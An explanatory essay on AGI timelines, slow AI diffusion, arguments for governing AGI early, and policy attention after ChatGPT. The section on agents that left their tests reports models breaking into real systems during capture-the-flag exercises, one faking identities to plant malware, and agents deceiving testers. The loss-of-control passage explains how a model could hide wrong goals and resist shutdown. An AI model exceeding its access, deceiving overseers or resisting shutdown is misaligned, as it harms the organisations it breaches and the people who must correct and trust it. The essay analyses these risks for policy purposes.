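Sarma and colleagues note that AI companies often reach near-perfect scores on a leading benchmark within two years of its release, and that questions from many widely used tests have leaked into training data. Some of the rise in scores therefore does not reflect better ability. But leaks cannot explain the new proofs, and a model can do very well on a test that has not leaked and still be hard to use at work.

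Narayanan, whose team at Princeton evaluates agents, blames unreliability. Suppose an agent gets 70% of tasks right. If it always succeeds on the same 70%, a company can give it those and leave the rest to its staff. But if it has a 30% chance of failing at any task, someone has to check all its work. None of the agent benchmarks his team looked at distinguished between these cases. The team also measured whether agents cope with small changes in their surroundings, can tell when they have failed, and fail in ways people can fix. Over roughly two years, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

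Small failure rates matter when an agent does a lot of work. An agent that handles 100 insurance claims a day, and gets each one right 99% of the time, gets through the day without a mistake only 37% of the time. Running three copies and taking the majority answer can help. If each copy is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority answer is right 97% of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

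Software engineering shows how the parts of a job that AI doesn't speed up can limit its gains. Narayanan divides the work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. If coding is about a third of the total, as he estimates, doing it instantly would make an engineer only 1.5 times as productive. He also says that every company his team examined that blamed AI for laying off engineers was already under financial pressure.

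He adds that the number of radiologists has grown since Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would replace them, and that employment of translators has stayed roughly stable although AI translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago. When a task becomes cheaper, people often want more of it. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so American banks opened more branches and employed more tellers.

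However, the number of bank tellers fell after about 2010, as customers began to bank online and by phone and needed branches less. Extra demand protects workers only while they are still needed for part of the job. Americans travelled far more in 1960 than in 1915 but kept far fewer horses, because engines had taken over all of the horses' work.

There are early signs that AI is harming some workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Effects on total employment and GDP remain small, but this is weak evidence about how capable AI is, because people still use it for few tasks. Todd reports that workers used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with the 4% most forecasters had expected.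 If AI saved a quarter of the time on those tasks, output per hour across the economy would rise by about 1.4%. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT's release, that increase would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for slow effects is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society, but over decades. They argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people use it, which leaves time to shape them, and that most of the obstacles to AI lie outside the laboratory.

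They start from a standard distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates it with law firms. A new language model is an invention, a research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading firms to use the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor split the process further into four stages:

- Methods, such as a better language model.
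- Applications, such as a coding agent that uses it.
- Early adoption, in which people learn what the application is good for.
- Adaptation, in which organisations, jobs and laws change to take advantage of it.

Adaptation is the slowest, and Narayanan said in July 2026 that it had not really started even in software. He speculates that it might eventually mean programs written for a single team, and perhaps no software companies.

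Factory electrification is their main historical example. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. The whole shaft had to turn even if only one machine was running. Many owners first replaced the engine with a big electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, and gained little. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines to suit the flow of work, often in cheaper single-storey buildings with room for an assembly line.

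Power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and more than half by 1920. Productivity surged only in the 1920s. Owners had little reason to tear down a factory that still worked, and they also had to train and hire people differently. Narayanan says the whole reorganisation took 40 years.

In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor objected to using ChatGPT's 100 million users in two months as evidence of fast diffusion, because opening an app out of curiosity is much easier than changing how one works. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for help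 with a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that AI reaches users faster than earlier technologies did, because nobody has to wait for cheaper computers or better phone lines, and that this probably makes diffusion slightly faster.

They have also changed what they emphasise about AI that improves itself. In the guide they wrote that the field was nowhere close to building such AI, and admitted in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if it were built. By July 2026 Narayanan thought that companies could build it in the laboratory, but denied that it would quickly put people out of work. Clinical trials would still take years, for example, and hospitals would still need permission to use the results.

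### AI that helps with its own adoption

An AI agent might be able to read a company's records, connect itself to old software and write new procedures, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. OpenAI already sends engineers to do this kind of work for customers such as John Deere, the tractor maker. If AI could do it instead, the shortage of people with these skills would matter much less.

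Suppose adoption in some industry would normally take 20 years, of which 12 are spent on technical and organisational work and eight on changing laws, running trials and waiting for contracts to expire. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the total falls to just over nine years. However capable the AI is, the total can't fall below eight years unless people also change the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

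The comparison with electricity may also understate what AI could achieve by directly replacing workers. Power was only a few per cent of most factories' costs, so a better source saved little until owners reorganised. Wages and salaries are more than half of US national income. An AI that could do a remote worker's whole job for a tenth of the cost would save an employer a great deal even if it used the same email account and attended the same meetings. New companies could also build themselves around AI from the start.

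Current agents are too unreliable for this, so electrification is a reasonable guide to the next few years. It would be a much worse guide to the years after an AI met METR's definition of AGI. Even then, hospitals, courts and power grids would probably change far more slowly than software companies.

### Late AGI and slow effects

LeCun and Marcus doubt that current methods will produce AGI soon. Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate claim, that AI's effects will be slow even if the technology advances quickly. They were puzzled when readers disappointed by GPT-5 in 2025 became more sympathetic to their essay, because the strength of a new model is not evidence for or against their thesis. Narayanan agrees with people who say AGI is already here, in the limited sense that existing models could transform the economy once people remove the barriers to using them.

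The two views can lead to the same economic forecast. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 followed by 20 years of adaptation and someone who expects AGI in 2043 followed by five years of adaptation both predict a transformed economy in 2048. But the first person expects two decades in which a few companies have AGI and most of the economy has barely changed. In that forecast, any danger that depends only on what the system can do would still begin in 2028.

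Different evidence would weaken each view. An AI that learned an unfamiliar job over a year as well as a person does would seriously weaken the view that current methods lack something essential, even if hardly any companies used it. A sudden doubling of productivity growth across hospitals, schools and factories would count against *AI as Normal Technology*, even if the AI responsible still could not learn that way.

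## Why the prospect is taken as a reason to govern in advance

Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2050 can both want governments to start preparing now. The usual argument for preparing needs only a fair chance that AGI comes early. It has five premises:

1. AGI may arrive within the time it takes to build institutions that could govern it.
2. AGI could cause severe harm, some of it irreversible.
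3. Competition gives developers too little reason to take care.
4. Governments that wait for certainty about the danger will have too little time to act on it.
5. Some measures available now do more good than harm.

If all five hold, governments should adopt those measures before AGI exists.

Two essays from the autumn of 2026 show how sharply people disagree about this. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. This rough estimate reflects several unsettled disputes about basic questions in AI, which he expects to remain unsettled until it is too late to change course. He therefore wants to pause AI development now.

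Almost three weeks earlier, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, had criticised the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX for calling for a slowdown. She argues that, whatever they believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way for them to avoid dealing with the harm AI already does. She points out that their warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Lennard objects to the warnings' political effect and does not try to show that AGI is distant or safe, so her criticism bears mainly on the fifth premise.

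### Time to build institutions

The LEAP experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Governments have taken about that long to build international institutions. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit them 13 years later, in 1987. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect in 1970, 25 years after the first atomic bombs fell. If governments began work on AI in 2026 and moved as fast as they did on ozone, they would have an agreement in 2039.

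That would be much too slow if AGI comes within a few years, as some company leaders expect. Sarma and colleagues see this possibility as a reason to hurry rather than give up. They compare AGI to a war over Taiwan, which American planners should prepare for even if they think it is unlikely.

Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, replies that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligence. He may be right, but the premise is about AGI, and a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 leaves an 80% chance that it won't have come by then. Rejecting the premise requires putting the chance near zero. Researchers' forecasts about mathematics were off by almost three decades, which is a reason not to be that confident.

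### Four kinds of harm

The simplest case is misuse, where the AI does what its user wants and the user wants to break into a hospital's computers or design a virus. The danger depends on whether attackers gain more from AI than defenders do. OpenAI argues that models with advanced hacking skills could help security teams find weaknesses first, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An advantage for defenders is more plausible in software, where a repair can reach millions of computers in a day, than in biology, where a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute.

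Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Problem* why they expect it. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. They argue that AI will not stop at the human level, and that a superintelligence will very likely pursue its own goals, which will very likely be the wrong ones.

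The concern about wrong goals arises because developers train a model's behaviour but do not write its goals directly, and they cannot yet read those goals reliably from its parameters. Two models could behave identically throughout training, one because it values honesty and the other because honest answers score well, and then differ the first time a lie would score better. Wrong goals could be dangerous because a system can't achieve much once it is switched off, so almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to prevent shutdown.

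This argument shows how control could fail, but is less convincing as proof that it almost certainly will. Developers can test models, correct many of the faults they find and use some models to monitor others, though these methods are imperfect. Researchers' estimates of the risk differ widely. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports odds of catastrophe of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton as putting the chance of extinction within 20 years at 10% on one occasion and the risk at more than 50% on another. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

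AGI could also concentrate power even if it obeyed its owners perfectly. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, told the Clearer Thinking podcast that this worry is separate from the risk of extinction, because anyone who could steer a superintelligence would be enormously powerful. Governments have always needed soldiers, clerks and tax collectors, who can refuse orders or go on strike. A ruler who could replace them with AI would no longer need their consent, and citizens might have no peaceful way to take power back.

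The last kind of harm is loss of work. In *The Slow Way*, Woodhouse describes "pyramid replacement", in which firms replace entry-level office staff first because AI can do their work most easily and firms value them least. Carpenters and dentists might have a decade longer. The employment gap for young people in occupations exposed to AI is consistent with the start of this process, but a pause in hiring would produce the same gap.

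Job loss is the easiest of these harms to repair afterwards, as long as the people who lost their jobs still have enough political influence to demand help. Nobody can recall a virus once it has been released, and a ruler who no longer depends on anyone is hard to remove.

### AI agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. According to the law firm Lowenstein, Anthropic then reviewed its own records of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations.

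Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, reports that on a single day in August the UK institute and OpenAI disclosed further escapes. One agent had faked identities to plant malware, and another had broken into a real website.

The Anthropic cases are not good evidence that the models were trying to get free. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice computer to find a hidden piece of text. According to Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, the instructions described a simulation with no internet access. That description was false because an outside company had misconfigured the environment. A model that believed the instructions could easily have mistaken a real company for part of the game.

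The deception in the British evaluation is more troubling. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, calls it part of a growing problem of control. But an agent may lie to people during an exercise because it thinks they are characters in it, so investigators need to know what the agent had reason to believe before they can interpret the lie.

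The incidents are much better evidence about ability and supervision. The agents could break into real organisations, and a misconfigured network was enough to let them try. Anthropic says its models ran without the classifiers and monitoring it uses to prevent misuse of its public models, but they had their safety training. That training did not stop them from acting on outside systems. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. It identified all three incidents the next day, which suggests they had gone unnoticed mainly because nobody had looked for them.

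Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, or about 43 in a million. That rate does not carry over to ordinary work, where nobody asks the agent to break into anything and more safeguards are on. The developers also did not permanently lose control, since they stopped the tests. Lowenstein judged that the two July disclosures did not establish a pattern across the industry but did make the risk more than hypothetical.

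### Whether the danger is too speculative

None of these incidents came close to killing everyone, and some critics think policy should not consider extinction at all. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls the extinction risk a story that the AI industry has imposed. In 2023 the journal *Nature* dismissed such talk as fearmongering. The critics are right that estimates like 10% or 50% are not measurements, since nobody has observed how often civilisations survive building superintelligence.

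A claim's source is a reason to check it carefully, but it doesn't make the claim false. MIRI has no AI product to sell, and Irving wants the industry to stop. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, sums up a common principle of risk assessment, that the larger the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention. People insure their houses against fire although most houses never burn down. The principle has limits, because anyone can invent a tiny chance of an infinite disaster, so the argument for early action is stronger when it starts from harms with a visible mechanism, such as misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, also want policies for such risks, though they reject superintelligence as the starting point.

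### What competition does to care

A developer that causes a disaster does not pay for most of it. Suppose a company can earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model six months early, but doing so adds 0.1% to the chance of a disaster that would cost the world $100 trillion. The expected damage is $100 billion. If the company is worth $1 trillion, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is $1 billion. In expectation, the company gains $9 billion by releasing early, while the world as a whole is $90 billion worse off. The figures are invented, but the gap exists whenever a disaster could cost more than the company has.

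Ordinary commercial pressure prevents some harm. Customers leave a company whose product leaks their data, and the company sees the loss in its next quarterly results. This pressure works badly against rare, enormous disasters, because a reckless company can look as safe as a careful one for years.

Rivals make caution even less attractive, because a company that waits may only let a competitor cause the same disaster. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, says this affected even Anthropic, which is known for its concern about safety. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports his claim that the company raced to be first because it thought itself the only responsible developer. If several companies each believe this about themselves, they will all speed up.

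Amodei's own behaviour that month also supports the premise. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Amodei called on the leading companies to slow down together, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him but the White House pushed back. Goertzel doubts the call was sincere, but a company that could slow down without losing its position would not need its competitors to join.

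### Collingridge's dilemma

The British writer David Collingridge described the problem of timing in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee what it will do. By the time they can see the harm, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol, for example, went on sale in 1923, and doctors warned about lead poisoning within a few years. The United States did not finish phasing it out for ordinary cars until 1996, and the last country stopped selling it in 2021.

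AI could leave less time to respond than petrol did. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in the two years a law takes to pass through a legislature. An agent that could do one day's work at the start of that period could do about three months' work by the end. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that there is a strong chance nobody will know when smarter-than-human AI will arrive until it is too late for an international response.

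However, the first half of the dilemma is an argument against early rules. People who cannot foresee what a technology will do are likely to regulate the wrong thing. In 1865 the British Parliament required somebody to walk in front of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag, and it did not fully drop the walking escort until 1896. A rule for AI could become outdated much faster. Suppose a law covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months, then after three years developers could match a model at the threshold with a sixteenth of the compute, and the law would not cover the new model.

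Collingridge favored decisions that are easy to correct. For AI, this could mean laws that expire unless legislators renew them, or thresholds that an agency can change each year. Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on signs that would trigger a review, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own. Agents already finish some week-long tasks, so such a review may be due soon.

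Waiting doesn't guarantee better rules either. Legislators who put off an imperfect rule may later write a worse one in a panic. City Journal observes that societies have usually settled questions like these over decades, through legislation and lawsuits, but that AI does not allow that much time. John Thornhill argues in The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) that a disaster could provoke a furious backlash and regulatory overreaction. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which left little time to study a long law.

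### What the measures are worth

Even if AGI is dangerous, a government needs something useful to do about it. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon's warning leaves this out. Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, gives part of an answer in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He distinguishes the abilities to develop AI safely, to evaluate how risky it is, and to hold back development when safety requires it. Safety research and outside testing build up the first two with fairly little sacrifice, while holding back development requires much more.

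A simple sum shows how much a government might reasonably spend:

spending limit = P(AGI by 2039) × P(severe harm given AGI) × share of harm avoided × cost of harm

With a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, a 5% chance of severe harm given AGI, and measures that avoid a tenth of that harm, the limit is

0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1% of the harm's cost. The 20% comes from the LEAP answers. The other two inputs are invented for illustration, and so is the $100 trillion in the table, which is somewhat less than a year of world output.

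| Change to the inputs | Limit as a share of the harm | Limit if the harm costs $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | $100 billion |
| 5% chance of AGI by 2039 | 0.025% | $25 billion |
| 0.5% chance of severe harm given AGI | 0.01% | $10 billion |
| 50% chance of severe harm given AGI | 1% | $1 trillion |
| Measures avoid a hundredth of the harm | 0.01% | $10 billion |
| Measures avoid none of it | 0% | Nothing |

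The inputs are multiplied together, so a tenfold error in any of them changes the answer tenfold. Someone who thinks both invented inputs are ten times too high still gets $1 billion, which would pay for a lot of testing. People argue least about the share of harm avoided, although the whole case fails if that share is zero. Sarma and colleagues make a related complaint about forecasts in general, which is that an official who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether any particular action would change that chance.

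The cost of a measure also includes the benefits it delays. Suppose AGI would add 1% to world output, or about $1 trillion a year, and a policy would delay it by one year. If there is a 20% chance that AGI is coming by 2039, the expected loss is about $200 billion, twice the central limit. The same inputs that support spending on safety research and testing therefore count against a one-year pause. Irving would reach a different answer, perhaps by the same method, because he thinks the danger is far greater and extinction would cost much more than $100 trillion.

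### Attention to present harms

A measure could also do harm by distracting from something more urgent. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made this objection in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, published in *Scientific American*, and argued for policy that keeps people from using AI to hurt others. Lennard's essay makes a similar case against the company leaders of 2026.

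In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about AI's current problems. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks, another read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

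Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table gives the average effect of the existential-risk headlines compared with no headlines.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
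| Immediate harm is likely | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would be serious | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for the chance that some would look true by luck. The two effects on existential harm and the February effect on immediate harm, all increases, remained statistically significant after the correction. The only decrease, in May, narrowly missed significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

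This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make individual readers forget about bias or job losses. It tells us little about parliaments, where debating extinction leaves members less time to discuss data centres. Participants in the experiments could raise one rating without lowering another, and they answered straight after reading. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

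Some measures would serve both causes. A duty to report serious incidents would cover an agent that breaks into a company's network and a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. Lennard's objection is much stronger against company leaders who talk about extinction but resist rules on anything else.

### Who gains from the rules

Matt Stoller, who writes about monopolies, argues in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026) that letting AI developers shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves is a more immediate danger than the machines. The Nation had earlier noted that Altman threatened to take OpenAI out of the European Union over its regulation, while proposing a system in which only firms rich enough to invest in safety could develop AI. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, sees the same self-interest in the story that superintelligence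 is inevitable and only its builders can keep people safe.

Rules can favour large companies. If complying costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and twice the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Legislators can reduce this advantage by applying expensive duties only to frontier models, which small firms cannot afford to train, and by paying testers who do not depend on the developers. The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to distrust a licensing system that Altman designed, but not to go without rules, since AI developers would then decide everything themselves.

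Another objection is that a country that restrains its developers will let its rivals take the lead. People who make this objection have usually accepted that competition discourages care, and they apply the same logic to countries. The objection is strong against a one-year pause by a single country with a six-month lead, but much weaker against a month of outside testing, especially if the company keeps working on its next model in the meantime. Protecting models from theft would even help a country keep its lead. Coxon wants international cooperation because "an arms race would be disastrous", as quoted in a hostile Daily Wire article. Whether countries could check that others were keeping an agreement is a separate problem.

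Strong controls could also produce the concentration of power they are meant to prevent. City Journal asks whether it is more dangerous to give everyone the most powerful models or to confine them to a few companies and institutions. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, favoured openness even after an OpenAI model broke into his company. He told Axios that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company distributes open models, so he has an interest in openness, but defenders do need good tools.

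Publishing a model's parameters and giving a government sole control of the best models can both be hard to reverse. Once parameters are public, nobody can recall every copy, and anyone can try to remove the safeguards. A government that alone controls the best models may be unwilling to give them up. Testing and incident reporting avoid most of this problem because they do not decide who may own a model. Licences and bans restrict ownership, so they need courts, legislators and outside inspectors who can overrule whoever enforces them.

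## How the release of ChatGPT changed expert and policy attention

Most of the arguments for governing AGI in advance are older than ChatGPT, but few politicians had paid them much attention before OpenAI released the chatbot on November 30, 2022. Less than a year later, 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on the dangers of the most capable AI models.

### Before November 2022

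The literature on long-run risks from AGI was small. Its best-known books were Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, held a conference at Asilomar, California, where participants agreed on 23 principles. Some dealt with familiar matters such as privacy, but in one the participants warned that advanced AI might transform "the history of life on Earth" and called for planning for it with matching care. Thousands of people signed the non-binding principles.

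In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its own AI principles, which 42 governments endorsed. Under these principles, AI systems of every kind should work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk. The principles did not mention AGI.

Governments were already paying attention to AI before ChatGPT's release. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes the US Congress of 2019 and 2020 as the most AI-focused to date, with 173 pieces of legislation that addressed or mentioned AI. A later edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), lists 75 national AI strategies. Governments released 24 of them in 2019, more than in any other year, and eight in 2023.

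Most of the rules legislators discussed were for particular uses, such as facial recognition, self-driving cars and software that screens job applicants. To apply such a rule, an official has to know what a system is for, which is easy with a program that reads number plates but much harder with a model that can write a poem or a computer virus.

### The release

OpenAI (2022) presented ChatGPT as a free "research preview" to learn from users' feedback, and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits. The underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training early that year. OpenAI then trained it for conversation with the methods it had used for InstructGPT, an earlier model that followed written instructions.

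ChatGPT's answers were better than InstructGPT's, but not different in kind. When a prompt said that Christopher Columbus had come to the US in 2015, InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT replied that he had died in 1506, then described what would have surprised him if he had come in 2015.

The bigger change was that the general public could easily use ChatGPT. Thompson (2022), in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, reports that GPT-3 took about two years to reach a million users and ChatGPT took five days. The comparison slightly favors ChatGPT because GPT-3 was mainly a paid service for developers, but it also shows how much access had widened. To get much out of GPT-3, people had to know that it existed and learn to phrase a request as text for it to continue, whereas ChatGPT users could just ask a question.

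ChatGPT let people test an AI system on tasks they chose themselves, rather than tasks a company had picked for a demonstration. A nurse or a tax lawyer could try something from their own work and judge the answer. Someone who asked for a spreadsheet formula and then, in the same conversation, for a tactful letter to a landlord saw one program do two unrelated jobs. Until then, most people had encountered AI as separate products, such as translators or spam filters, and had little reason to think that one system could do the work of all of them. Users could also see ChatGPT fail, and OpenAI warned that it sometimes gave "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

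### From GPT-4 to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and reported that it scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in about the bottom 10%.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated eight days after GPT-4's release, asked all AI labs to verifiably pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. GPT-4 could stay in use. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. The letter also called for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large collections of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

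In *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, Kahn (2023) reported the first signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development on March 29. By May 5 the letter had 27,565 signatures. No leading company paused, and Musk launched his own AI company that summer.

Yoshua Bengio also signed the letter, as Mila announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer*. Bengio founded Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. In July he told the US Senate that researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but that he and others now thought it could come within a few years or a couple of decades.

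Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. One of his reasons was that thousands of copies of a model can share whatever each learns, which brains cannot do. He had not signed the pause letter, and argued for far more research on keeping AI under control. Both men had helped to invent the methods behind ChatGPT, so politicians could not easily dismiss them as uninformed.

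Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) proposed that the government consider licensing or registration for models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities", with safety tests before release and some form of international oversight. He also suggested a new agency to issue the licences, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. According to the law firm Pillsbury, senators from both parties supported the idea of a federal AI agency, but Congress did not create one.

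Christina Montgomery of IBM, another witness at the hearing, disagreed with Altman about what to regulate. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), she asks Congress to regulate specific uses of AI, most strictly where the risk is greatest, rather than the technology itself. Her approach would cover a bank that used a simple program to reject loan applicants unfairly, whereas a licence for the most capable models would not apply to that program. However, it would do little about a model that could help someone design a virus until a person tried to use it that way. IBM sold AI to businesses for defined purposes and OpenAI built frontier models, so each witness proposed rules that suited their company fairly well.

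On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it. The statement proposed no measures, so people who disagreed about a pause could all sign it.

In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test models before release, share information about risks, and tell people when content came from AI. President Biden signed an executive order on October 30 that included reporting requirements for advanced models. Two days later, Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries acknowledged that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to study the risks together, but set no limits on any model. Britain also announced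 an AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. Stanford HAI describes the reactions as mixed because some experts wanted stronger measures.

### AGI and the models already in use

A head of government could now discuss human extinction without embarrassment, and a company could tell senators that its purpose was AGI. Yet most of the practical work that followed was about existing products. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. One was about journalism and another about faked election videos. At the hearing where Altman spoke, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, played an AI imitation of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT, and said that his biggest nightmare was the loss of jobs.

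Concerns about current AI products and about AGI apply to the same general-purpose models, which millions of people use and which are a step towards AGI. Voters also had immediate questions about homework, copyright and fraud that officials could act on.

The pause letter asked about propaganda and lost jobs in the same paragraph as the loss of control of civilisation, so readers could take it as a letter about either. The combination annoyed some people. The letter's organisers cited 12 works as evidence of serious risk, 11 of them from before ChatGPT. One was a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who publicly objected to the letter because they thought it distracted from the harm that companies were already doing with AI.

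### Before and after

Many measures of attention jumped after ChatGPT came out. The article counts below come from *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), the figures on regulation from *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), and the witness counts from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

| Measure | Before | After | Source |
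|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on AI per month in selected outlets | 132 | 842 | *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* |
| Local US officials who want government to regulate AI | 56% (2022) | 74% (2023) | Hatz and colleagues |
| Mentions of AI in legislatures, 80 countries | 1,247 (2022) | 2,175 (2023) | Stanford HAI |
| AI bills proposed in the US Congress | 88 (2022) | 181 (2023) | Stanford HAI |
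| Witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI | 18 (2022) | 131 (2023) | Stanford HAI |
| AI-related laws passed, 128 countries | 39 (2022) | 28 (2023) | Stanford HAI |

The survey of local officials is the most informative of these, because it put identical questions to people about six months before the release and about six months after it. Hatz and colleagues had 524 complete responses in 2022 and 504 in 2023, from random samples of officials in counties, towns and cities. With samples that size, the standard error of the difference is about

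√(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 524 + 0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 504) ≈ 0.029

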